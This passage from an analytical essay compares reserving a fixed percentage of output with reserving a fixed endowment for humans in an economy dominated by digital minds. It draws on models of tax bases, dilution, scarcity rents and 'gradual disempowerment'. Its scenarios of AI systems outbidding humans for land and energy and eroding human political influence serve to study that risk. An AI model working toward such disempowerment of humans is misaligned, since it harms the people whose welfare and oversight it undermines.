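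A larger endowment could make digital minds lose much more. *Sanctuary for Humans* proposes permanently reserving either the Earth or the whole Solar System for humans, on the grounds that one star system is a tiny part of the universe. In the long run, either would be a very small loss, since the Sun is only one of between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars that, by Ord's estimate, humanity could affect. But if the whole Solar System were reserved, digital minds might have to leave it before they could build anything large, and the journey to the nearest star would take more than eight years at half the speed of light. If that held up all later expansion, reserving this one star system would lose them about 25 galaxies.

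The loss from a delay depends on who bears it and how patient they are. A mind that discounts the future by 1% a year would lose about 0.08% of the future's value from a one-month delay, eight times what the 0.01% fraction takes. The loss could be larger in a race. If one group of digital minds pauses for a month to protect humans while its rival keeps doubling every year, it ends up about 6% smaller than the rival and stays so while both grow at the same rate. If every group pauses together, the loss for the month is a quarter of a galaxy. Greenblatt lists impatience and uncoordinated competition among the reasons a slight concern for humans might not be enough.

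### What growth does to each cost

The table compares the Earth's sunlight with a 0.01% fraction at four sizes of economy, using Ord's figures for total power.

| Energy available to the economy | Total power (watts) | The Earth's sunlight, as a share of the total | A 0.01% fraction, in multiples of the Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 100% | 0.0001 |
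| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 200,000 |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| All the stars humanity could affect | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁵ |

In the first row, the endowment is ruinous for digital minds, while the fraction takes almost nothing from them. The two take the same amount when the economy uses 10,000 times the Earth's sunlight, which is one part in 200,000 of the Sun's output. After that, the endowment stays at one planet's sunlight and becomes a smaller and smaller proportion of the economy. The fraction, fixed at 0.01%, takes more with every new star, until it covers about 2 million of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. On Bostrom's estimate, reserving that many galaxies would rule out 10⁵⁴ digital lives. Reserving the Earth's sunlight would rule out about 5 × 10²⁸.

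## A percentage or a quantity of what, and how does each change with growth?

A promise of 0.01% of the Solar System's mass would entitle humans to about 33 times the mass of the Earth. But nearly all of the Solar System's mass is in the Sun, where nobody can mine it. If the promise excluded the Sun and Jupiter, the same 0.01% would be roughly the mass of the Moon. Both readings are reasonable, but the first gives humans about 2,600 times as much as the second. A fixed fraction therefore means little until the parties agree on its base, and the recorded size of some bases can stay small while the economy grows.

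### Choosing a base

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, faced this problem when they proposed a limit on space mining. They leave out the Sun, and perhaps Jupiter, whose gravity may make its material too costly to lift out. They would measure planets and large moons by surface area and asteroids by mass. They expect interested parties to push for whichever unit suits them. Helium-3, for example, lies close to the surface, so a mining company would prefer a limit on mass, which would let it strip a very large area while using little of its allowance.

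Anyone drafting a human reserve would have similar choices to make:

| Base | Who could measure it | How someone could understate it | Do unclaimed resources in space count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matter | Surveyors, with space probes | By declaring some bodies unusable | Only if the promise includes them |
| Energy | Grid operators, or astronomers for a whole star | By counting energy in use instead of energy available | Yes for starlight, no for energy in use |
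| Land or volume | Surveyors | By leaving out the seabed, underground space or orbits | Only if the promise includes them |
| Computing | Chip makers and data-centre operators | By hiding sites or using an outdated measure of performance | No, since the hardware has to exist |
| Income | Tax authorities | By moving profits, or by spending inside a firm without a sale | No, until they earn something |
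| Wealth | Markets and professional valuers | By keeping firms private and valuing them low | Only after someone has legal title |

Physical bases are fairly hard to falsify, but equal amounts can differ enormously in value. Humans' 0.01% of the Earth's land would be about 15,000 square kilometres, or 1.8 square metres per person. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on wealth after full automation, Trammell and Patel (2025) put pasture in Montana at about $920 an acre. At that price, each person's plot would be worth about 40 cents. In the centre of a large city, it might be worth thousands of dollars. Volume is a worse base than land, because nearly all of the Solar System is empty space.

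Energy has the advantage that its use is hard to hide. Nearly all the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, so an outsider with an infrared telescope could estimate the total, though not who used it. Computing is easier to conceal and harder to compare, since one chip may do far more useful work than another that performs the same number of operations.

Income is the obvious base today because governments already measure it to tax it. But much of what an automated economy produces might never appear as wages or household spending. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider an economy in which AI systems own all the capital and use part of its output for their own purposes. In such an economy, taxes on wages raise almost nothing, and taxes on human consumption miss most of the output. If human consumption fell to 1% of output, for instance, a promise of 0.01%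 of consumption would give humans one millionth of output, a hundredth of what a promise of 0.01% of total output would give them.

Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the AI systems' capital directly, which they compare to harvesting a tree that keeps growing. In their simplest model, capital K produces gross output AK each year, including the capital that hasn't worn out. The AI systems spend a fraction 1 − γ of this output on themselves, and the government takes a fraction τ of the rest for humans.

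1. Humans receive τγAK this year.
2. Next year's capital is (1 − τ)γAK, so a higher τ gives humans more now and less later.
3. If humans have logarithmic preferences and value next year's well-being at β times this year's, the best rate for them is τ = 1 − β.

With β at 0.96, the best tax rate is 4%. If γA is 1.2, capital still grows by about 15% a year after the tax. Humans who cared more about keeping their consumption even over time would take more, about 11% in one of Korinek and Lockwood's examples. Digital minds would probably object to the model because it gives their welfare no weight, but it still shows how much the tax base matters. At γ = 0.9, a tenth of gross output never reaches the base, whatever the tax rate.

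Wealth includes output that owners reinvest, but someone has to put a value on that wealth. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess. A company whose main asset is a secret algorithm can report almost any valuation until someone buys the company.

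A fraction of natural resources would pay little at first. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so someone who owned 0.01% of them would get about 0.0005% of world income. They expect the 5% to rise toward 100% if growth eventually fills the world with solar panels and robot factories. A fraction of resources would then pay as much as the same fraction of income, but in the early years, when humans might need the money most, it would pay only a twentieth as much.

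Any base that covers only some places can also shrink if what it counts moves elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and starts sending all new investment to the one with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a 5% return, the investor needs around a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the other country. At a 100% return, a year is enough. They add that new technology may let capital be used in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

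### Who owns the stars nobody has reached?

Counting unclaimed resources changes the size of a percentage share more than any of these accounting tricks. A 0.01% share of the energy humanity now uses is about 0.12 watts per person. The same percentage of the Sun's output is about 5 trillion watts per person, but nobody can yet collect more than a tiny part of that output.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) worry that whoever reaches space resources first will keep them. They estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, half of Ord's figure for the number humanity could affect. Accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's energy output. They also think star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, partly because defenders could spread dust along the approaches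 to destroy fast-moving ships. One country or company could dominate all the others without taking anything they already had.

If the reserve covered only claimed resources, humans would have to collect their 0.01% from each new owner, perhaps billions of light years away. They could instead insist on owning particular stars before anyone set out, but those stars would then be a fixed quantity. Any fraction of all accessible resources is also a fixed quantity, though less obviously. The economy can grow a trillionfold without adding any stars to the total, which shrinks a little each year. A fraction grows with the economy only if the total it is taken from does, as output, income, wealth and energy use all do.

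### A fixed quantity of what?

A fixed endowment avoids arguments about the total, but the parties still have to choose what to hold constant.

| Form of endowment | Who could check it | How someone could short-change humans | Do unclaimed resources in space count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Banks, plus statisticians for its buying power | Through price rises that the official index misses | No |
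| Energy | Anyone with a meter at the point of delivery | By supplying it as low-grade heat, or at the wrong place or time | Only if humans also get collection rights |
| Territory | Surveyors | By drawing the boundary tightly, or damaging the land from outside | Only inside the boundary |
| Bundle of goods | Inspectors and the people who use the goods | By lowering quality | No |

The endowment in the running example, a quantity of goods and services equal to today's world output, falls between a sum of money and a fixed bundle of goods. Measuring it requires a price index, and relative prices could change a great deal in an economy run by digital minds. A literal bundle needs no index but goes out of date. Even a generous bundle drawn up in 1925 would have left out penicillin, oral contraceptives and digital computers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse list among the inventions of the past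 century.

A fixed amount of energy is more adaptable. At present rates it would be about 1,200 watts per person, and if machines became ten times as efficient, those watts would do ten times as much. An endowment of energy, land or raw materials therefore lets humans benefit from better technology, though not from expansion into new places. A bundle of finished goods lets them benefit from neither, but it protects them better if technology gets worse or knowledge is scarce, so people who mainly fear hunger might reasonably prefer it.

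### More people, smaller portions

Let f be the fraction, Y the economy's output, E the endowment and N the number of humans. Each person gets fY/N from the fraction or E/N from the endowment. If the population grows at rate n and output at rate g, the payment from the fraction grows at g − n, while the payment from the endowment shrinks at n. Any lasting population growth therefore reduces each person's payment from the endowment, but the payment from the fraction falls only if the population grows faster than output.

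Population growth doesn't change when the two promises become equal, but it does change how much each person receives by then. Suppose the economy doubles every 25 years and the population grows by 1% a year, which is far faster than the Census Bureau expects but possible if people live much longer or want large families. At that point, after about 330 years, each person would receive around $560 a year under either promise, instead of the $15,400 they would receive without population growth. If the endowment had promised every person $15,400 a year, digital minds would by then be paying 28 times today's world output.

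Population growth also changes which humans get the money. Trammell and Patel point out that if governments permanently limited inequality, the future could belong to the people with the highest birth rates. Equal payments per person would have much the same effect. A group that starts as 1% of humanity and grows by 2% a year, while the rest of the population stays constant, would receive half of either reserve after about 230 years.

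### A share granted once

A society could give humans 0.01% of all wealth once, or guarantee that they always have 0.01% of it. A one-off grant is a stock that grows or shrinks depending on how humans invest and spend. A guarantee of 0.01% of output every year is a flow, which humans can spend in full without reducing next year's payment.

A percentage of capital and the same percentage of income also pay different amounts from the start. Trammell and Patel note that capital has usually earned 20% to 40% of income in developed countries, with most of the rest going to workers. At those rates, a 0.01% stake in all capital would yield 0.002% to 0.004% of income, and it would yield 0.01% only once machines did all the work.

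To see how a one-off share changes, let r be the yearly return on the holding, c the fraction of it that humans spend each year and g the growth rate of total wealth. After t years, the holding has grown by a factor of exp((r − c)t) and the total by exp(gt). Dividing one by the other gives the share:

s(t) = s(0) exp((r − c − g)t)

If the return on the human holding (r) equals the growth rate of total wealth (g) and humans spend 1% of the holding each year, their share of total wealth halves in about 69 years. This dilution doesn't require anyone to become poorer. With r and g both at 3%, total wealth grows eightfold over those 69 years while the human holding grows fourfold. But a 10% share would fall to 0.01% in about 700 years.

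Humans can keep their share of total wealth constant on their own only if they spend no more than r − g of their holdings each year, where r is their investment return and g is the economy's growth rate. If r equals g, they can spend nothing. If they spend a larger fraction, c, someone has to add c + g − r of their holdings each year to maintain the share. For example, if humans hold 0.01% of total wealth, r equals g, and they spend 1% of their holdings a year, the top-up is one millionth of total wealth a year. Digital minds would have to pay this very small amount indefinitely.

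Fast growth makes poor investments much more damaging. In an economy that doubles every year, humans who spent nothing and whose investments grew at nine tenths of the economy's growth rate would lose half their share every decade. They could lose more by holding assets that depreciate quickly. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, lose 30% of their value each year. A one-off grant of 0.01% of the world's computing hardware would be worth about half as much after two years and less than 3% as much after ten, even if nobody else built any more.

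### Why patient investors end up with nearly everything

Trammell and Patel's essay gives a reason to expect humans to be on the losing side of this formula. Inherited wealth hasn't already taken over, they argue, because capital currently needs workers. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich accumulate more capital, its return falls and wages rise, which limits inequality. Once robots can do all the work, extra capital stays useful without extra workers, and this limit disappears.

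Inequality would then stabilize only if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Even then, it might settle at a Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person has everything. The highest recorded national figure is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But people save at different rates, and if some persistently save more than others, their share keeps rising. Large investors also often earn higher returns because they can afford better advice and have access to private companies. Eventually, nearly everything belongs to those who start richest, save most, invest best for the long run and commit themselves and their heirs to continuing.

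Investing best here means following the Kelly rule, which is to take the amount of risk that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an investment is equally likely to double the money put into it or to lose 60% of it in any year, for an average gain of 20%. After one good year and one bad one, an investor who puts in everything turns $100 into $80. Someone who puts in a third each year, the Kelly amount, ends up with about $107, and someone who stays in cash still has $100. If the managers of a human reserve take too little risk, the human share shrinks, but too much risk can wipe out the money people live on.

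Trammell and Patel mostly have human heirs in mind, but digital minds with property rights could do well on nearly every item on their list. They needn't age, could live cheaply, and could copy an investment policy exactly from one generation to the next. Humans' main advantage would be starting with almost all the wealth. A commenter on the essay expects the human share to fall to roughly zero anyway, because rapid change would create new kinds of capital and AI systems would understand them first.

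The argument's arithmetic is sound, but its conclusion depends on two conditions that might not hold for long: nobody redistributes wealth on a large scale, and differences in saving and returns persist. Trammell and Patel themselves think AI might narrow the gap in returns by making small savings easier to pool. Many digital minds might also save nothing if copying pushed their pay down to their running costs. Their owners or creators would then be the patient investors, and some of them could be human.

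Paying humans a fraction of output every year would protect their income from all this, because they wouldn't need to outperform anyone, but it wouldn't protect their ownership. Trammell and Patel note that capital would still become completely concentrated in the long run under a flat tax paid out equally to everyone. Humans could receive 0.01% of output indefinitely while owning almost none of the capital that produced it.

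### A promise made in company shares

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the AI company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund could make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups, such as workers harmed by AI. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports the company as saying that about 20% of its shares will go to the public good, including pledges by founders and employees.

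The fund is for general public benefit and is unrelated to digital minds, but it shows how much a percentage can depend on the way growth is measured. If each 50% step builds on the one before, a tenfold rise in value contains five complete steps and could bring the fund to 15%. If each step is half of the original baseline, the same rise contains 18 steps and could bring the fund to 41%. Either way, the board can decide not to add anything.

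Issuing new shares can also dilute a stake. If a company with 100 million shares sets aside 5 million and later issues 25 million more, the 5% stake becomes 4% unless someone adds shares to it. The fund's share of Anthropic could grow while its share of world wealth fell, if other companies grew faster. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so the people it is meant to help don't hold the shares themselves.

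### When the fraction overtakes the endowment

The crossover in the running example, at 10,000 times today's output, is about 13.3 doublings away. The table shows how long that would take at three growth rates, and how much later the crossover comes with a narrower base. It assumes that natural resources keep earning 5% of income and that human consumption stays at 1% of output.

| Humans receive 0.01% of | Doublings needed | Output doubles monthly | Output doubles yearly | Output doubles every 25 years |
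|---|---|---|---|---|
| All output | 13.3 | 13 months | 13 years | 330 years |
| Income from natural resources | 17.6 | 18 months | 18 years | 440 years |
| Human consumption | 19.9 | 20 months | 20 years | 500 years |

Some economists think an economy of software workers who can copy themselves in moments could double every month. At that speed, a fixed percentage would be worth more than a fixed quantity after about a year, though people could starve in that time if their share didn't buy enough food. If the economy doubled every 25 years instead, it would take more than ten generations for the percentage to be worth more.

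Each tenfold increase in the fraction shortens the wait by only 3.3 doublings. At the slowest speed, a 1% fraction of all output still needs 166 years to reach the crossover, and a 10% fraction needs 83. Reaching the crossover doesn't make up for the smaller payments in the years before it. If humans counted everything paid since the beginning, the 0.01% fraction would catch up with the endowment only after 16.8 doublings, or about 420 years at the same speed.

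### Debt and equity

Humans promised a fixed quantity of resources are like lenders to a company, who are owed a set amount however well the company does and get it in full unless the company can't pay. Humans promised a fixed percentage are like shareholders, who get a part of whatever the company earns.

Suppose the economy has grown to 100,000 times today's size and then shrinks by 95% in a war or a financial collapse. The fraction falls from $154,000 per person to $7,700. The endowment stays at $15,400 per person, and its cost rises from 0.001% of output to 0.02%, which digital minds could easily afford. The endowment could be paid in full unless output fell below today's level.

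The endowment is also much better for humans if growth starts slowly. After 50 years at a 25-year doubling time, output is four times today's and the fraction pays each person about $6 a year. The endowment still pays $15,400, but this takes a quarter of everything the economy produces. Like a heavily indebted company, such an economy might struggle to invest, and digital minds would have good reason to ask for relief.

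Korinek and Lockwood present public ownership of AI companies as insurance. If AI stalls, the returns are modest, but people still have their wages. If AI transforms the economy, wages and the taxes on them fall while the shares become more valuable. This insurance works well against losing one's job to a machine, but badly if the machine economy slumps after humans have already lost their jobs, because they then have nothing else to live on.

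The value of protection against slow growth depends on how likely slow growth is. Suppose output either stalls at 10 times today's level or reaches a million times. The fraction pays $15.40 a year in the first case, three tenfold steps below the endowment, and $1.54 million in the second, two tenfold steps above it. Someone with logarithmic preferences, who gives each tenfold step equal weight, would choose the fraction unless the chance of stalling was above 40%. But nobody can live on $15.40 a year, and logarithmic preferences treat starvation like any other proportional loss. A person with no other income should probably refuse the fraction even if the chance of stalling is far lower.

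The choice could also affect what humans want from the economy. Shareholders often welcome a risky expansion that lenders would rather prevent, since lenders gain nothing if it succeeds. Similarly, humans with a fixed percentage would have a stake in fast growth, even if it were dangerous, while those with a fixed quantity would mainly want the economy to survive.

### One eighth is three doublings from the whole

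Steady growth also limits how long humans can wait before reserving physical resources. Elvis and Milligan propose that, while growth remains exponential, humanity should use at most one eighth of the Solar System's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness. Their rule limits everyone's use and reserves nothing for humans in particular, but the same reasoning applies to any reserve of territory or matter.

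A limit of an eighth is less cautious than it may seem. By their estimate, an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times all the known iron reserves on Earth, but a million is only about 20 doublings. If the space economy grew by 3.5% a year, roughly the long-run rate for iron use since the early Industrial Revolution, it would double every 20 years and reach the limit in about 400. Use would then grow from an eighth to everything in three more doublings, or 60 years. Adding the Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune that may hold ten times as much material, would provide only about 60 more years.

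Elvis and Milligan chose three doublings as a compromise. One or two would leave too little time to stop. Small errors in the estimated growth rate would make the predicted date of exhaustion unreliable if there were five or more. They want people to adopt the limit long before it matters, because restrictions are easier to agree on before anyone has an interest in breaking them. They also want a full survey first. At the current rate of 15 planetary missions a decade, visiting each of the Solar System's nearly 200 round worlds once would take 130 years.

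Digital minds could make all of these periods much shorter. If the space economy doubled every year, it would reach one eighth in about 20 years and use up the rest in three more. If it doubled every month, it would use up the last seven eighths in three months. A reserve of 0.01% is especially easy to set aside too late. At Elvis and Milligan's growth rate, an economy would go from using 99.99% of the Solar System's materials to using all of them in about a day. If it doubled every year, that would take about 76 minutes.

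## Could the share lose buying power or influence while output grows?

Reserving physical resources early may matter on Earth as well as in space, because people may not be able to afford them later. Suppose a person receives $15,400 a year and spends $10,000 on things that machines could make or do, such as clothes, software and medical advice, and $5,400 on food, housing and energy. Automation then makes the machine-made goods 100 times cheaper, while demand from digital minds makes food, housing and energy ten times more expensive. The person could buy ten times as many machine-made goods as before for $1,000, but the remaining $14,400 would buy only about a quarter as much food, housing and energy.

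### Which goods would become dearer?

Not everything can become cheap at once. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, stresses that prices matter only relative to each other, so if robots become cheaper relative to food, food becomes more expensive relative to robots. Goods that depend on something in fixed supply, such as land on Earth, are the most likely to become more expensive. Energy and raw materials are also limited, though better technology could expand their supply for a long time. Computing should become much cheaper because factories can keep making chips, even though an advanced Nvidia chip cost about $60,000 when Korinek was writing.

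A scarcity rent is the income from owning something in limited supply. Korinek and Stiglitz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, expect that as AI systems multiply, they will push up these rents until ordinary people can't afford land or energy. The effect would be mild at first, because AI systems would compete mostly for things people hardly use, such as silicon, and humans would gain from cheap AI labour. Eventually, the human population could shrink even without a famine, because people who couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for their children might have too few to replace themselves.

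How much rents rise depends on how easily producers can use other things in place of land. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for output:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

Here A is technology, L is human and AI labour, K is machinery, W is land, and the three exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, landowners always receive a fraction c of output. Because the amount of land never changes, rents rise in proportion to output. If land is harder to replace than the formula assumes, Korinek and Stiglitz expect landowners' fraction of output to grow as well.

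If land prices rose in proportion to output, an acre of Montana pasture that costs $920 today would cost $920 million in an economy a million times larger. Someone with $15,400 could then buy a piece slightly bigger than a sheet of A4 paper.

History is a reason to doubt that this will happen soon. Korinek says land was worth far more relative to other things before the Industrial Revolution than it is now, although output in advanced countries has since grown about 20-fold. Skyscrapers and other inventions let people do more with the same land. Barnett thinks innovation could keep human wages up for many years after AI can do every job, and he is pessimistic mainly about the long run, when technology nears its physical limits. Even 1% productivity growth a year would multiply productivity by 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. His forecast is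 about wages, and people with another source of income, such as a reserve, could still live well. But they would have to spend that income in the same markets for food and land.

### Going hungry in a rich economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "absolute disempowerment" for a future in which humans struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Firms might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need, because other customers are more profitable. Financial markets might become too fast and complex for people to take part in. Entertainment in virtual worlds could still be abundant. Pueyo also worries about the price of essentials, and points to the role of biofuels in recent famines, when demand for fuel competed with demand for food.

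The scenario assumes that AI can replace humans in nearly every role, that competition pushes firms and governments to replace them, and that no unprecedented redistribution makes up for lost wages. It also requires AI systems, or the organisations they run, to have a lot of spending power of their own.

A large enough reserve removes one of these assumptions, because it is a form of redistribution. It largely answers the worry about supply chains. If humans had a guaranteed income equal to today's world output, they would be as big a market as the world economy is now, and firms would have good reason to serve them. Under the 0.01% fraction, the human market would reach that size only after the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The worry about land and energy is harder to answer, because being a big market doesn't help when other buyers can pay far more for the same land or energy.

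### A formula for the human share

In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) uses a small model economy to work out who gets a scarce good. People in the model buy an automated good, a scarce good such as land, and everything else. Song discloses that generative AI was used extensively for the algebra, simulations and drafting, and that the human authors must still check all the proofs by hand before submission. The result that matters most for a reserve can be derived in three steps.

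Suppose everyone has already decided how much to spend on automated goods. Let Z be the purchasing power that remains, not counting the scarce good itself, and let m be the share of Z that humans hold. Let V be the total value of the scarce good, and let e be the share of the good that humans own. Suppose also that everyone, human or digital, spends a fraction d of their remaining wealth on the scarce good.

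1. Total spending on the scarce good is d(Z + V). This must equal V, so V = dZ/(1 − d).
2. Humans spend d(mZ + eV) on it.
3. Dividing human spending by V gives the human share of the scarce good: (1 − d)m + de.

If d is 0.5 and humans have 0.01% of other purchasing power, the result depends almost entirely on what they own:

- If they own none of the scarce good, they get 0.005% of it.
- If they own 0.01%, they get 0.01%.
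- If they own half, they get about 25%.
- If they own all of it, they get about 50%.

A 0.01% share of the Earth's land is 1.8 square metres per person, about the size of a single bed, while a 25% share is roughly 4,500 square metres.

Humans who own half the land use only a quarter of all land because they trade the other quarter for other things. In the model, this trade benefits them by raising their share of those other things from 0.01% to about 25%. The model covers a single period, so selling the land and leasing it out are equivalent, but over a longer time they would have very different effects on humans' descendants.

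In the formula, Song assumes competitive markets, a single scarce good in fixed supply and similar tastes for everyone, and leaves out status and political power. Different tastes could help humans considerably. If humans had 0.01% of all income and spent half of it on farmland, while digital minds spent a thousandth of theirs, humans would get about 5% of the farmland. They would lose this advantage if digital minds wanted the same fields for solar panels.

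### When would scarcity rents rise?

Rents don't always rise when automation improves. In Song's model, Z is whatever people don't spend on automated goods, so the scarce good rises in price only if total spending on automated goods falls. Suppose an economy has 100 units of basic resources, d is 0.5, and people use 80 units to make automated goods. The scarce good is then worth the remaining 20. If better technology cuts the resources used for automated goods to 20 units, the scarce good's value rises to 80. But if lower prices lead people to buy so many more automated goods that making them takes 90 units, the scarce good's value falls to 10.

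The outcome depends on how quickly people's desire for the automated good levels off. If everyone is alike, rents rise when a 1% increase in consumption lowers the value of a further unit by more than 1%. With logarithmic well-being, that value falls by exactly 1%, which is the dividing line. Song simulated a 100,000-fold rise in productivity, on a scale where the scarce good's price couldn't exceed 10. The price rose by 7.1 when desire levelled off quickly and fell by 3.7 when it levelled off slowly.

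The argument that a tiny share is enough because human wants level off is weaker if digital minds also soon have all the automated goods they can use. They will then spend their remaining money on land and other scarce things, and humans will have to bid against them.

But digital minds might instead want ever more computing. The model doesn't apply well to that case, because its automated good uses no land or energy and computing uses both. Taken literally, it would predict falling rents, because people would put more of their resources into the automated good. Song also simulated two economies in which computing hardware was the scarce resource. In one, technology got more out of a fixed stock of hardware while demand stayed the same, and the rent on the hardware fell from 64 to almost nothing. In the other, the hardware set a hard limit on output while people still wanted more, and its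 rent rose from 446 to 607. Energy would probably be more like that hard limit in an economy of digital minds that keep copying themselves.

### What each kind of reserve could still buy

The table applies the formula to four reserves, with d set to 0.5. In it, total purchasing power grows while the amount of the scarce good stays the same. This extends Song's model, in which basic resources are fixed.

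| What humans receive | Their share of the scarce good when the economy is 1,000 times today's | When it is 1,000,000 times today's |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum equal to today's world output each year | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01% of all income, including rents | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.01% of all income except rents | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Half of the scarce good and no other income | 25% | 25% |

A fixed sum of money is the most vulnerable to losing buying power. It buys more land than the fraction does at first, but the amount it buys halves each time the economy doubles. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on inequality after AI takes over all work, similarly advises investors to hold stocks rather than bonds, which pay a fixed sum.

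Tying the sum to a price index would help only if the index reflected what humans buy. Suppose machine-made goods become 100 times cheaper and goods that depend on land become ten times more expensive. An index that gives machine-made goods a weight of 90% would rise by just 1%. But a person who used to spend 30% of their income on goods that depend on land would need three times as much money to buy the same things. Digital minds would do nearly all the spending in such an economy, so an index based on everyone's purchases might give human food almost no weight. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest regularly adjusting people's income to keep pace with the prices of scarce resources.

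A fraction of income keeps pace with total spending, but humans lose part of the benefit if the income counted leaves out rents. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) points out that some gains from AI go to the owners of scarce inputs such as energy, land and data. A promise of 0.01% of AI companies' profits would miss those gains. Including them shouldn't be especially difficult. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that nobody can move land abroad to avoid a tax, and that taxing it generally doesn't reduce the supply.

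An endowment of land or energy lets people keep using it however high its price rises. People who own their fields can grow food on them even if an acre sells for $920 million. But they would be under great pressure to sell. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that humans may be less patient than AI systems, and that AI systems may earn more from the land and so could offer more for it. Korinek and Stiglitz propose limiting such sales, which would create "a type of human 'reservation'", and giving humans permanent rights to a flow of energy, since people use energy up.

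In Song's model, if humans owned half the land and could neither sell nor lease it, they would have twice as much land for themselves as in the earlier example, but only about 1/2,500 as much of everything else. Forbidding sales but allowing leases of limited length would avoid most of that loss.

The land's future value in trade is less certain. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the blogger Beren compares humans to the European aristocracy, which owned most of the land and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Within 100 to 200 years, it had become a minor force at best. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital with much higher returns, and most of the gains went to newcomers. Aristocrats who kept their land still had somewhere to live and farm, but the land could buy a much smaller part of the new economy. Similarly, if humans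 reserved the resources that are scarce today, digital minds might value other resources more.

### Status, and compared with whom?

Positional goods and famous originals can't become abundant for everyone. Korinek argues that people would still value the Mona Lisa as a status symbol even if anyone could have a nearly perfect copy. Astral Codex Ten predicts that land on Earth and authentic artworks will rise sharply in value as populations spread through space. Humans who held the Earth as an endowment would therefore own much of what collectors wanted, while humans who received a small fraction of income might be unable to afford it.

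If humans compare themselves mainly with one another, the choice between a percentage and a quantity hardly affects their status, because doubling everyone's income leaves the same people at the top and the bottom. Their status would depend much more on how they divide the reserve among themselves.

If humans compare themselves with digital minds, population matters as well as wealth. Let N be the number of digital minds per human. If humans receive 0.01% of all income, the average human is about N/10,000 times as rich as the average digital mind. At 1,199 digital minds per human, the limit in the earlier example of equal payments, the average human would have about an eighth of the average digital mind's income. At a million per human, the average human would be 100 times as rich as the average digital mind. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a similar future, in which emulations work for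 subsistence wages and retired humans live off fast-growing investments. Humans in such a world could own a tiny part of it and still seem rich to most of its inhabitants.

Humans might not feel like aristocrats if they compared themselves with the richest digital minds instead. Nobody knows whom they would compare themselves with. Astral Codex Ten suggests that rich and poor humans might live on different planets, so that an average person in the year 10,000 has never met anyone with a different level of wealth. Distance could similarly make the wealth of digital minds easier to ignore, although it would do little for someone who was bothered just by knowing about it.

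### Political influence and self-defence

Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for a future in which humans remain rich in absolute terms but steadily lose economic influence. They compare this to the cultures of many Indigenous peoples in North America, which are now relatively marginal within modern states, even though modern tools have let Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and share it more widely. Humans could similarly live well while digital minds decided what nearly all of the economy was for.

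Money affects politics partly through lobbying and advertising. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign, which influenced laws and public attitudes. If influence were proportional to income, a 0.01% fraction would always give humans 0.01% of the influence, while a fixed endowment would give them 0.0001% once the economy was a million times today's size. The fraction is better by this measure, but 0.01% would decide something only if rival groups of digital minds were almost evenly matched.

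Citizens also have influence today because governments need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and an unpopular government has to worry about protests and coups. Automation could weaken all these checks. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to the "rentier states" that live on oil revenue and can be less responsive to their people. Redistribution doesn't restore citizens' influence and may reduce it further, because a government that supports its citizens gains economic leverage over them.

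How humans receive a reserve could affect their influence as much as the reserve's size does. A yearly payment leaves them dependent on whoever pays it, whereas direct ownership gives them some control. Song notes that owning computing hardware may bring access to data, the ability to exclude others and political influence, even when the hardware earns no rent. Similarly, holding 0.01% of companies' voting shares would give humans at least a small say in decisions, which the same amount in cash would not.

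Self-defence depends even more directly on relative resources. Someone with 0.01% of all resources can hold off everyone else combined only if each unit used for defence cancels about 10,000 units used for attack. If humans had only the sunlight that reaches the Earth and digital minds had the rest of the Sun's output, defenders would need an advantage of about 2 billion to one. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that star systems may be easy to defend against attackers who have to cross the space between stars, but this would hardly apply to attackers orbiting the same Sun.

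### Can a rich minority do without power?

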